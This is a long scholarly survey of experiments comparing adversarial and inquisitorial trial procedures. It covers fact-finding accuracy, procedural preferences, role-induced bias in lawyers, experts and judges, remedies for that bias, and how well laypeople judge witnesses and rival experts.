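The models' results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how parties and judges behave. Experiments can replace some of those assumptions with observations, but few researchers have run the two procedures side by side. The best-known attempts began in the early 1970s at the University of North Carolina, where the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, then a graduate student, staged simplified trials.

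### Does hearing two sides counteract bias?

The team's first study, *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), tested an argument by the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Fuller thought people tend to settle too soon on a familiar explanation of an unfamiliar case, and that hearing two opposed advocates counteracts this.

College students had to decide whether a man who was attacked in a tavern had responded with more force than the law allowed. The experimenters wrote fifty short facts about the case, half supporting lawful self-defence and half against it. To make half of the students expect guilt, the experimenters first read them similar cases in which most defendants had acted unlawfully.

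In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each announced the 25 facts that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one person announced all 50, sorted into the same two groups. In both versions, the students deciding the case only listened.

Students with no prior expectation reached similar verdicts whether they heard one presenter or two. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more convicted after hearing one presenter. The difference was largest partway through, when these students had heard only the incriminating facts. The side whose facts came last also had more influence on the verdict.

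In their 1977 review of the team's book *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Diamond and the legal sociologist Zeisel suggested that this happened because listeners expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what he tells them, but may assume that a single presenter is balanced and be less critical. If they are right, the protection against bias came from knowing which side each speaker represented. The experiment included neither cross-examination nor a better search for evidence, so the protection didn't depend on them.

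Damaska accepted the findings but denied that they had much to do with finding the truth. The students never had to work out what had happened. They heard facts they were apparently meant to take as true and applied a legal standard to them, so he thought the experiment was closer to a comparison of closing arguments. There was also no correct verdict to check against, so the expectation of guilt that some students resisted may have been right.

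The even split of the facts was another problem. Damaska compared the situation to Buridan's donkey, which cannot choose between two equal haystacks without a push. An expectation of guilt may be enough to change the verdict when the facts are split 25 to 25 but make little difference when they are split 35 to 15. Damaska also thought the difference between the two versions might disappear if the experimenters told the students to convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

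His main objection was that the inquisitorial version had no active judge. The students sat in silence while someone read out facts already sorted by which side they helped, which is how evidence reaches an adversarial court. Thibaut, Walker and Lind had recognised that their judges were passive, but still thought their design was a large step towards the pure models, at least on the inquisitorial side.

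That defence is only partly convincing. A single neutral presenter partly resembles inquisitorial procedure, but the usual worry is that inquisitorial judges form a theory of the case from reading the file. The experimenters instead gave students the same expectation under both procedures. They therefore tested how well each procedure counteracts an existing bias, not which one creates more bias.

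Diamond and Zeisel thought that the team had made the procedures more different than they are in practice. In European courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence, while some American judges keep firm control of their trials and ask questions at crucial points. Diamond and Zeisel called some of the book's inquisitorial procedures parodies, such as one in which the judge learns everything by questioning the parties and decides when she has heard enough. They concluded that even if the adversarial version did better in the laboratory, this could hardly show which real system is better, especially since the best arrangement might lie between the extremes.

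The team also repeated its experiments in France, Germany and England, and published a cross-cultural version of the bias study in 1976. Using foreign subjects helps to answer the objection that Americans respond well to adversarial trials because they are used to them. It doesn't answer Damaska's objection, because a French student who listens to one presenter is still not acting as an investigating judge.

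### What partisans look for and what they pass on

A common argument for adversarial trials is that partisan lawyers find more facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in another tavern case. Zemp knocked his old friend Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The dispute was over whether Adams had used more force than he needed to.

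The students worked in separate cubicles. Each had five chances to buy facts about the case with points. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as a real investigation gets harder once a lawyer has found the obvious evidence. The students believed that any points they kept would increase their pay. After the last purchase, they chose which facts to send to the judge.

The experimenters told half the students to advance the interests of one of the two men, and said that their pay would depend partly on winning. These students were the partisans. The other half, whom Lind and colleagues called court-centred, had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. Every student also heard whether the opposing lawyer was a partisan or court-centred. Finally, the experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts that a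 student bought would favour the student's side. (Court-centred students had no side of their own, so the researchers assigned them one for the purpose of counting.)

The table averages the results over both kinds of opponent. A bias score of 0 means students passed on the same mix of facts they had found, and a score of 1 means they passed on only the helpful ones.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by court-centred students | Facts bought by partisans | Bias score of court-centred students | Bias score of partisans |
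|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than the court-centred students only when most of what they found hurt their client. In the other two conditions they bought slightly fewer, though those differences could easily be due to chance. Lind and colleagues suggest that court-centred students stopped once they felt confident about what had happened, while partisans stopped once they thought they had enough to win, which takes longer with a weak case.

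This is some evidence against the argument that only competition makes people search. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a neutral investigator needs a large bonus to look for both sides' evidence. The court-centred students had no stake in the verdict and lost points for every fact they bought, yet in two of the three conditions they searched about as hard as the partisans. Perhaps they took their instructions seriously, or perhaps they had nothing more interesting to do during the experiment. An official with a heavy caseload might be less diligent.

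The same doubt applies to the partisans. Diamond and Zeisel pointed out that each student had only one case, so a student who was losing had no other case to work on and might as well keep searching. An overworked public defender who learns early that a case is weak may instead seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a client with better prospects. Diamond and Zeisel suggested giving each subject a series of cases with different chances of success, to show whether lawyers with weak cases search harder or give up.

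Partisans differed much more clearly from court-centred students in which facts they sent to the judge. They sent almost nothing that hurt their client, while court-centred students sent nearly the same mix they had found. Partisans were a little more forthcoming when they faced another partisan, with an average bias score of about 0.85, compared with 0.95 against a court-centred opponent.

Lind and colleagues hadn't expected this and guessed that it was an accident. A student in a real contest may want to win so badly that he mistakes some harmful facts for helpful ones and passes them on. In support, they found that students who overestimated how many facts favoured their side also tended to pass on a less biased selection (correlation −0.60). Diamond and Zeisel thought it might be deliberate. Defence lawyers, for example, often ask their own client about his criminal record in front of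 the jury, because the prosecutor will bring it up anyway and it does less damage if the defence mentions it first.

### A tilt towards the weaker side

Many of the students' supposed opponents did not exist, so Lind and colleagues paired the students on paper after the experiment to see what evidence a judge would have received in total. The next table shows the share of the evidence favouring one side when the lawyers found it and when they passed it on. In the middle row, that side is the partisan's client.

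| Pair of lawyers | 25% when found | 50% when found | 75% when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two court-centred lawyers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One partisan and one court-centred lawyer | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |

Two partisans gave the judge an accurate picture of an evenly balanced case, because their omissions cancelled out. When most of the facts they had found favored one side, they made the case look closer than it was.

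The weaker side's extra searching is enough to explain this. When two partisans faced each other, the one with 25% of the facts on his side bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of which would have helped him. His opponent bought 17, about 13 of which would have helped him. If each passed on only the helpful facts, about 35% of the evidence before the judge would favour the weaker side, and Lind and colleagues observed 36%. If both had bought the same number of facts, that share would have been 25%, the same as in the full set of facts.

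Partisans didn't give the judge more information. All types of pair supplied about 18 to 20 different facts on average, with no reliable differences between them.

Lind and colleagues saw a possible advantage in the tilt. The facts that lawyers find may not be representative of all the facts about a case, and two court-centred lawyers will pass that distortion on to the judge. Partisan lawyers partly correct it. But Lind and colleagues also noted that partisans make the same correction when the evidence really is one-sided, which leads the judge to underestimate the stronger case.

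Suppose 25% of the evidence the lawyers find favours the driver. Half the time this is bad luck and the full evidence is balanced, and half the time 25% of the full evidence really does favour him. Court-centred lawyers show the judge 25%, which is wrong by 25 points in the unlucky cases and right in the others. Partisans show her 36%, which is wrong by 14 points in the unlucky cases and 11 in the others. The average error is 12.5 points either way, so by this measure partisans do better only if more than half of all lopsided findings are bad luck. The experiment can't show how common that is, because the experimenters fixed what the students would find.

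A judge who knew about the tilt could also correct for it. If she had learned from experience that an apparent 36% is usually 25%, partisan lawyers would do little harm when the evidence was truly one-sided, but she would lose their benefit when it wasn't.

Lind and colleagues partly anticipated the objection that the procedures in these experiments aren't inquisitorial. They granted that in a purely inquisitorial system the judge would investigate and the parties would have no lawyers. But real inquisitorial systems make substantial use of lawyers to produce evidence, so it makes sense to study what those lawyers do. They also warned that their results apply to a real court only as far as it resembles one of their simplified versions.

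Lind and colleagues used the Soviet criminal courts as the model for two court-centred lawyers. They thought German criminal courts were more like the mixed pair, since defence lawyers there are partisans and prosecutors are less so. If so, the experiment's results imply that German judges see evidence tilted by roughly 10 percentage points towards the defendant, whether his case is strong or weak. Lind and colleagues thought this might suit a society that wants to give defendants a constant advantage. But a German judge has the file and can ask about whatever the lawyers left out, and the experiment had no judge to do that.

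### Experiments with an active judge

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek came closer to reproducing a real inquisitor in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Two people disputed a sum of money in front of a referee, and the experimenters knew who deserved to win. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came up, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The researchers could therefore check whether the hidden fact came out and whether the referee decided correctly.

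Which procedure worked better depended on what the parties knew beforehand. When only the party who deserved to lose (the researchers called him Mr. Wrong) knew the fact that would discredit him, the inquisitorial version exposed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial version did better on both measures when Mr. Right, the party who deserved to win, had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

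The cyclist case suggests why this might happen. If the family doesn't know that the car has a recorder, its lawyer won't think to ask for the log, and the driver won't mention it. A judge who is free to investigate may discover it by asking general questions. Once the family hears that such recorders exist, its lawyer can ask about one specifically and has a strong reason to keep asking. Milgrom and Roberts's model also relies on the wronged party having the evidence.

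If the result holds outside the laboratory, rules about disclosure before trial matter a great deal to the comparison. When an adversarial system makes each side hand over its documents, many disputes in which the parties would not have known about each other's evidence become disputes in which they do. When parties can keep their files private, the honest side has to guess what the other side's files contain. Which procedure is more accurate would then depend on how much the parties know about each other's evidence when the hearing starts.

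In some hearings, the decisive fact never came out. These hearings test Shin's model, in which an adversarial judge gains her advantage by holding silence against the party more likely to have evidence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their referees didn't reason this way. *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004) reports that inquisitorial referees were more accurate in such hearings, contrary to Shin's prediction.

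Shin's mathematics is still correct, but the people in this experiment didn't draw the inference it requires. Professional judges might, especially if the law specifies who bears the burden of proof.

Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the money equally, as Block and Parker had expected from Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Splitting is a safe choice for someone who has heard two plausible stories and can't tell which is true. If one party deserves all of a $100 stake, an equal split always gives him $50. A referee who awards everything to the more believable party, and is right 60% of the time, gives him $60 on average but leaves him with nothing the other 40% of the time. Criminal courts have no middle option when they decide guilt, so this result is more relevant to arbitration and lawsuits over money.

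In 1997 Peter Murray, who taught a seminar on civil trials at Harvard Law School, tried to make the comparison more realistic than a laboratory game with a referee. As he describes in *A Comparative Law Experiment*, his students tried the same simulated road accident case under American federal procedure and then under German civil procedure. The case was based on a real one tried in Maine in 1974. A student named Cluney had hurt his back as a passenger in a collision at a junction. Borak, the driver of the other car, was certain that she had stopped at the stop sign, but a neighbour had seen a car roll slowly through without stopping. The driver of the car Cluney was in admitted to doing 50 mph where the limit was 25.

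Murray reproduced differences that the earlier studies had left out. The lawyers in the American trial began with a full file of pretrial statements, medical reports and exhibits, while those in the German trial had only their own client's material and public records such as the police report. Murray presided over both trials. The same students served as witnesses and fact-finders in both, but the teams of lawyers were different. The lawyers recorded their hours, and the other participants wrote down how fair, accurate and efficient each procedure seemed.

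The exercise was realistic, but the fact-finders couldn't forget the first trial when they heard the second, so their two decisions weren't independent. There was also no film of the junction to show whether Borak had stopped, so the decisions couldn't be checked against what had happened. Murray found the numbers interesting but not statistically significant, and he wrote that a single simple case can't establish an advantage for either system. He valued the exercise mainly because it let the students experience the difference between the two kinds of trial.

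### Which procedure people trust

Many experiments have asked people which procedure they prefer. Preference is much easier to measure than accuracy. In one study in Thibaut and Walker's book, participants took part in a hypothetical case of business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some didn't know. After a trial and a verdict, both the participants and observers favoured the adversarial procedure.

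Another study let college students from the United States, England, France and Germany choose between procedures, and all four groups preferred the adversarial one. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that students from countries without adversarial trials chose them too. In *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), the psychologist Hans Crombag wrote that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedure, whatever they are used to at home.

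To find out what people liked about adversarial procedure, Thibaut and Walker varied whether there were two lawyers rather than one, whether the lawyer was on the client's side, and whether the client had chosen the lawyer. Each of these features made participants more satisfied, by about the same amount, but observers were more satisfied only when there were two lawyers. Whether the judge was active or passive made no difference to how just an adversarial trial seemed. This suggests that a court could let its judge ask more questions without making the trial seem less fair, as long as the parties kept their own lawyers.

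None of this means that people think adversarial trials are better at finding the truth, and Thibaut and Walker themselves came to doubt that they are. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they separated disputes mainly about what is true from disputes mainly about how to divide something fairly, and associated inquisitorial procedure with truth and adversarial procedure with justice.

In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that ordinary people generally thought adversarial procedure produced less truth but more justice than inquisitorial procedure, in both civil and criminal disputes. They also thought adversarial procedure was better at producing justice than truth, and inquisitorial procedure was better at producing truth than justice.

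In a second study, litigants' views of the adversarial procedure depended heavily on whether they won, while their views of the inquisitorial procedure didn't change with the outcome. This is a reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys. If parties judge an adversarial trial's accuracy by whether they won, their opinions are poor evidence of how accurate it was. The inquisitorial ratings were steadier but could also be wrong, since Sevier measured perceptions of the procedures rather than their accuracy.

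Sevier's *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020) reports three more experiments. Participants found a decision more legitimate when the procedure suited the dispute. They preferred adversarial procedure when the relationship between the parties mattered a lot, and inquisitorial procedure when it mattered little. A legal system that wants public acceptance might therefore use both. Experiments of this kind can't show whether matching procedures to disputes in this way would also produce the most correct decisions.

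### From students to judges

By 2022 there were about four direct comparisons of how well the two procedures find facts, apart from the 1973 study of lawyers and Murray's classroom trials. They were the 1972 bias study, the experiment by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, Block and Parker's further analysis of some of the same data, and Sevier's 2014 studies of perceptions. Only the two Block and Parker studies had both an active inquisitorial decision-maker and a known right answer, so all the direct laboratory evidence on the procedures' relative accuracy comes from a single set of data.

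The experiments also relied on untrained college students. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether students represent the wider public even as litigants, since educated people may be less willing to hand control to a judge. Students are plausible substitutes for jurors, who are also untrained, but less plausible ones for inquisitorial judges, who question witnesses for a living, usually have to give written reasons and see hundreds of cases in a career. If training and practice make people better at questioning, student experiments underestimate how well inquisitorial procedure works. Legal scholars have often assumed that career judges are better at finding facts, but they have seldom tested this.

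Using amateurs may also put adversarial procedure at a disadvantage, because cross-examination takes years to learn. Damaska saw that this would make a fair experiment hard to staff. In the United States, it is hard to find people practised at both questioning witnesses and deciding cases, and in continental Europe, it is hard to find lawyers who can cross-examine. An experiment in either place would give one procedure more experienced participants.

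Mock verdicts have no real consequences, and Damaska noted that mock fact-finders are less reluctant to convict than real ones. The few studies that have examined whether people decide differently when they think their verdict is real have had inconsistent results. A general readiness to convict would matter less if it affected both procedures equally, because the experiments measure the difference between them. The lack of consequences would matter more if real responsibility changes how people do the job, for example by leading an investigating judge to ask an extra question that a student in the same role would leave out.

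## How partisan and investigating roles bias the people who hold them

The partisan law students in Lind and colleagues' 1973 experiment chose which facts to leave out. Taking a side can also change what people believe about a case, which is harder to guard against because they usually don't notice it. Researchers call this role-induced bias and have found it in lawyers and in the experts they hire. An inquisitorial judge has no side, but before the trial she may have read the prosecution's file or ordered the defendant's detention.

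### Lawyers who come to believe their own side

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested whether people can drop a side's view once they stop representing it. In their first experiment, 149 students in Bonn acted as interns for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of Hans, a construction manager accused of stealing €5,200 from his employer's safe. All the students read the same evidence. A technician was "at least 95%" sure that he had seen Hans hurry out of the accounts office at about 7:15 p.m. A manager had seen Hans at 8 p.m. at a school 45 to 50 minutes away. The students had 20 minutes to outline a speech for their side, then predicted how real judges would decide the case, earning €5 if they were right.

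By then the participants' roles had ended, and they could earn money only for accuracy. Still, 64% of the former prosecutors predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the former defenders. On average, the former prosecutors put the probability of Hans's guilt at 66%, and the former defenders put it at 50%. In a second experiment, with 92 participants and a €100 prize paid in one case out of ten, 56% of the former prosecutors and 40% of the former defenders predicted a conviction.

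The statistical evidence for the gaps in predicted verdicts is weak. The first gap is significant only on a one-sided test, and the second narrowly misses significance even on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.07). The evidence is stronger for the 16-point gap in estimated guilt in the first experiment, which is about three and a half standard errors. The gaps also don't show which group was wrong. Three of the four judges whom Engel and Glöckner consulted would have convicted Hans, so the former prosecutors were right more often.

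Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools work in groups of three on a Supreme Court case about insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as the judge. About 50% of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. The 30-point gap between the two sides has a margin of error of 11 points.

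Most of these students had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier. Those who had known for five days showed almost the same gap, so whatever causes it works quickly. Spamann points out that the gap is compatible with 70% of the students being unbiased. The students made their predictions just after arguing, whereas practising lawyers often have to advise a client before arguing anything.

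Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, ran ten experiments with 3,104 people. Merely paying people to advocate changed their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment, even when they could also earn money for accurate beliefs. According to Melnikoff's *Reporting Summary* (2020), the last two experiments tested professional lawyers, and the samples were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. The results are good evidence that lawyers have this bias, but the bias may be small, since the studies were designed to detect small effects.

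Adversarial roles may affect more than predictions. In *The Adversarial Bias*, a review of the research, Simon (2025) argues that they also skew people's motivations and emotions. In two earlier experiments, reported in *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020), people in opposing roles attributed to their opponents the mirror image of their own distortions. A lawyer who thinks this way can dismiss the other side's confidence as bias when it ought to make her less sure of her own case.

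### Experts who know who hired them

Experts are supposed to be impartial whoever pays them. The psychologist Daniel Murrie, who evaluates offenders for courts, recalls in UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* that for years he would have called his profession unbiased because its rules require it. He and his colleagues then tested this, and reported the results in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

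In one experiment, 108 paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists each met a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. They then scored the same four sex offenders' files on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

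A detailed account of the experiment, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), reports that the effect was stronger on the more subjective scale, a 40-point psychopathy checklist with items such as whether the offender is superficially charming. Prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts. On the three files with clear effects, the prosecution expert's score was over six points higher in more than a quarter of opposing pairs, a gap that should occur by chance only 2% of the time. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* notes that six points can matter because 30 is the usual danger threshold. On the other scale, which leaves less to judgement, the difference was significant for only one of the four offenders.

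In real trials of sex offenders, opposing evaluators' scores for the same person had an agreement coefficient of 0.39, according to Palo Alto University, and the differences favoured whoever had hired them. Court records can't show whether working for one side caused this, because lawyers choose their experts and may pick ones who already lean their way. In their experiment, Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, so the lean must have come from the assignment. Each expert spent only about 15 minutes with the lawyer, whereas real experts may work with one for months.

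Experts are unlikely to notice this bias in themselves. When asked who was most vulnerable to it, older participants named younger ones, newcomers named experienced ones, and public employees named private practitioners.

### Judges who start with a theory

Damaska worried that a judge who has read the investigation file will look for evidence that fits it. The German criminal-law scholar Bernd Schünemann and his colleagues found that judges who had read the file convicted more often than judges who hadn't. That alone doesn't prove that the file misleads judges, since it may also contain good evidence of guilt.

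Some judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, then decide whether he is guilty. In a Swedish experiment, 64 judges read eight scenarios in which they either made the detention decision themselves or learned what a colleague had decided. The judges rated the incriminating evidence as stronger, and were more likely to convict, when they had ordered detention themselves than when a colleague had. They may have been trying to stay consistent with their first decision. But some of the difference may arise because judges who chose detention had presumably found the evidence strong already, while a colleague could have ordered detention on evidence they found less convincing.

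Swedish prosecutors showed a similar change in Lidén, Gräns and Juslin's *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (2019). Their assessments were reasonably balanced before and during the decision to prosecute, but tended more towards confirming guilt once they had pressed charges. When the suspect was under arrest, a comparison group of 60 law and psychology students leaned towards guilt at every stage. Experience may therefore help officials stay neutral until they commit themselves.

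Merely forming a provisional view seems to do less damage. In Germany, a judge must decide before the trial whether the evidence is strong enough to proceed. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested the effects of such early assessments and of the order of evidence by giving Hans's case to mock jurors online. In the larger of their two studies, 332 people read the incriminating evidence first, the exonerating evidence first, or the two mixed together. About half had to say midway through which verdict they leaned towards. The table gives the statistical model's estimates for this half.

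| Order of evidence | Leaned towards conviction halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The evidence that people read last influenced them most, and asking them which way they leaned made no detectable difference. In the smaller study, of 221 people, reading the incriminating evidence first also lowered the estimated probability of guilt by about 12 points compared with a mixed order. The difference in verdicts could have been due to chance.

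Engel and colleagues conclude that provisional assessments are little cause for legal concern because people correct for their early leanings. That conclusion may be too optimistic about real judges. A judge who has kept a defendant in jail for months has a reason to keep believing the defendant is guilty, whereas a mock juror loses nothing by changing their mind.

The results also bear on who should speak last. German defendants have the last word, while American prosecutors may answer the defence's closing argument. Engel and colleagues favour the German rule because it protects the innocent, but it doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In the smaller study's version of the case, the statistical probability of Hans's guilt given the evidence was above 99.9%, so ending with the exonerating evidence moved people further from the conclusion the evidence best supported.

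### How one story takes over

Psychologists have proposed that a single mechanism explains much of this bias: people try to combine conflicting evidence into one coherent story, and the emerging story changes how strong each piece of evidence seems.

Suppose a juror in the cyclist case starts to think that the driver ran a red light. The woman at the bus stop now seems observant, and the passenger seems like a loyal friend covering for the driver. These impressions make the red-light story more convincing, which makes the woman seem even more reliable. Psychologists model this as a network in which facts and conclusions strengthen or weaken one another until they reach a stable pattern. A client or a one-sided file could create the initial leaning toward one side.

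Some of this reasoning is sensible, because a witness is probably less reliable if good evidence contradicts them. But a randomly assigned role carries no information about whether Hans stole the money. If prosecutors and defenders come to weigh the same testimony differently, at least one group is mistaken.

Engel and Glöckner measured this by asking students to rate similar evidence twice. Before the case, students read everyday stories, such as one in which a bystander was 95% confident about who had brought flowers for a colleague, and rated how convincing the evidence was on a scale from −500 to 500. After predicting the verdict, they rated the corresponding evidence in Hans's case. Those in the prosecution role rated the exonerating evidence 125 points lower than before and the incriminating evidence about the same. Those in the defence role rated the incriminating evidence 55 points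 lower and did little to inflate the exonerating evidence.

Once Engel and Glöckner accounted for these shifts, the role no longer predicted the verdict. Differences in which evidence the students looked up couldn't explain the bias. However, the students gave the second set of ratings after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match those predictions. In the later study of mock jurors, the shifts were about the same size whatever the order of the evidence, so the shifts alone don't explain why the last evidence counted most.

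### What an opponent can correct

If the fact-finder hears both sides, opposite biases can cancel out, as with the rival engineers' speed estimates, but only if the biases are about equally large. In Froeb and colleagues' model of competing interpretations, partisan interpretations don't cancel out, and the court's errors favour the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely.

An opponent can't counter a lawyer's bias in decisions that the lawyer makes alone. In a simulation with laypeople, Simon and Melnikoff (2024), in *Zeal Spillovers*, found that an adversarial role skewed participants' decisions about whether to seek an indictment and their views of a case before plea negotiations. Prosecutors decide on indictments without the defence, and they usually have more power and information than the defence in plea negotiations. A trial might expose their bias, but there is no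 trial if the defendant pleads guilty.

In negotiations, the two sides' opposite biases can combine to prevent a settlement that would leave both better off. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides know the odds, the plaintiff will accept anything over $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If each side thinks its own chance of winning is 65%, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $45,000, so they go to trial.

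Engel and Glöckner looked for this in a third experiment, with just 29 participants. Prosecutors named the smallest fine they would accept, defenders named the largest they would pay, and the fine was set at the midpoint if the offers overlapped. Prosecutors averaged 70 days' income and defenders 18. Some of that gap may have been ordinary haggling. Engel and Glöckner argue that neither side had reason to exaggerate, but under a midpoint rule, a prosecutor who would settle for 50 days can raise the fine by five days by asking for 60, provided the offers still overlap.

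An inquisitorial judge's bias is harder to offset because nobody with the opposite bias shares the decision. The defence can still argue against her theory, and the 1972 bias experiment suggests that hearing two opposed presenters weakens an expectation of guilt. But the students in that experiment only listened, whereas a judge's theory also affects which questions she asks, and the defence may not notice what she has left out. Adding judges may help somewhat. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, describes an experiment in which panels made fewer errors than individuals, even when they only counted votes. But if all the judges on a panel have read the same file, they may share the same wrong theory.

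### Remedies

Telling people to be neutral has little visible effect. Spamann told some students in a message that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points among these students and 31 among others who had learned their roles in class, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the message.

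More demanding exercises have worked better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This eliminated both the bias and the failed negotiations it caused. The participants weren't lawyers, and they were arguing about facts. Taking more time might also help. In Engel and Glöckner's first two experiments, the slower half of participants showed no reliable bias, although unbiased people may find the decision harder and so take longer.

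One possible remedy for bias in experts is to have the court appoint them. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how experts assess a witness's credibility. Each received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ reliably, but the evidence they found most compelling did. On a scale from −1 (all for the defence) to 1 (all for the alleged victim), that evidence averaged −0.88 for the defence's experts and −0.69 for the alleged victim's. The average for the court's experts was −0.75, which wasn't reliably different from either. The letters differed in what they said about the case, so the experiment can't separate the effect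 of being hired by one side from the effect of reading a one-sided account.

Otzipka and Volbert also asked roughly half of the participants to use a method from intelligence analysis. These participants listed the evidence in a matrix, checked it against each possible explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method didn't make their choice of evidence any more balanced.

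Another option is to blind the experts by having an intermediary send them the file without revealing who is paying. Murrie and colleagues' experiment supports this indirectly, because the experts' beliefs about who had hired them were enough to change their scores. Blinding wouldn't stop a party from ordering five reports and using the most favorable one, so it would work better if parties had to disclose every report.

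Blinding experts or having the court appoint them does not remove ordinary disagreement between them. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, prosecution experts' scores for one offender ranged from about 12 to 35 out of 40. A court that appoints a single expert may get a score at either extreme, with no second expert to reveal how uncertain it is.

The Swedish results support having the trial heard by a judge who didn't order the detention. In a second experiment, 80 law students evaluated the evidence either piece by piece or only as a whole. Evaluating it piece by piece made the total evidence seem weaker but didn't change their decisions about guilt, so changing the judge looks more promising. Some bias would remain, because the judges also found detained defendants less trustworthy in general, and a new judge will usually know that the defendant has been in custody.

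## Laypeople facing rival experts and cross-examination

Jurors must decide what to believe even when a lawyer or hired expert slants the case, intentionally or not. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how much an opposing expert or cross-examination helps them.

### Judging one speaker

American judges tell jurors to assess a witness's honesty partly from their "demeanor upon the witness stand". Most people are bad at this. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to assume that people were honest.

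Hardly anyone is much better at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that when Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores, the best was about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have reached. People with experience in judging deception did no better than people without it.

People also seem to look for the wrong signs of lying. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011), they strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), which can hurt an honest witness who muddles her dates. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as innocent defendants usually are.

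The 54% figure comes from experiments that usually contain as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this even split. People who recognised truths and lies at the same rates as in these experiments would be right about 60% of the time if 90% of the statements were true, and about 48% of the time if only 10% were.

Hearing a second witness doesn't necessarily make a juror more accurate. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other, one of them is lying, and a juror assesses each separately at Bond and DePaulo's rates. She is right about both 29% of the time (0.61 × 0.47) and wrong about both 21% of the time. The other half of the time, she thinks both are honest or both are lying, so she has to guess. Her overall accuracy is again 54%. To do better, she needs to compare what the witnesses say as well as how they say it.

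### Two experts and a maths problem

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether people can learn from two informed experts with opposite interests. They gave 324 students at a large American university two-choice maths problems from a college entrance test. Each student had 60 seconds per problem, earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave the problem blank. A control group worked alone.

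In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students to act as experts on each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the rest that the answer was "a" or "b", and either could lie. The helpful expert gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly, while the opposed expert's gains and losses were reversed. Everyone knew these rules, but the other students didn't know which expert was which.

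This is cheap talk, so in theory the students should have ignored both experts. According to the paper's abstract, competition alone nevertheless improved their decisions, but the detailed results are weaker. Students who heard the two experts earned about 6 cents more per problem than the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They answered significantly more problems correctly, but that gain was no longer significant once Boudreau and McCubbins separated out the cases in which both experts told the truth.

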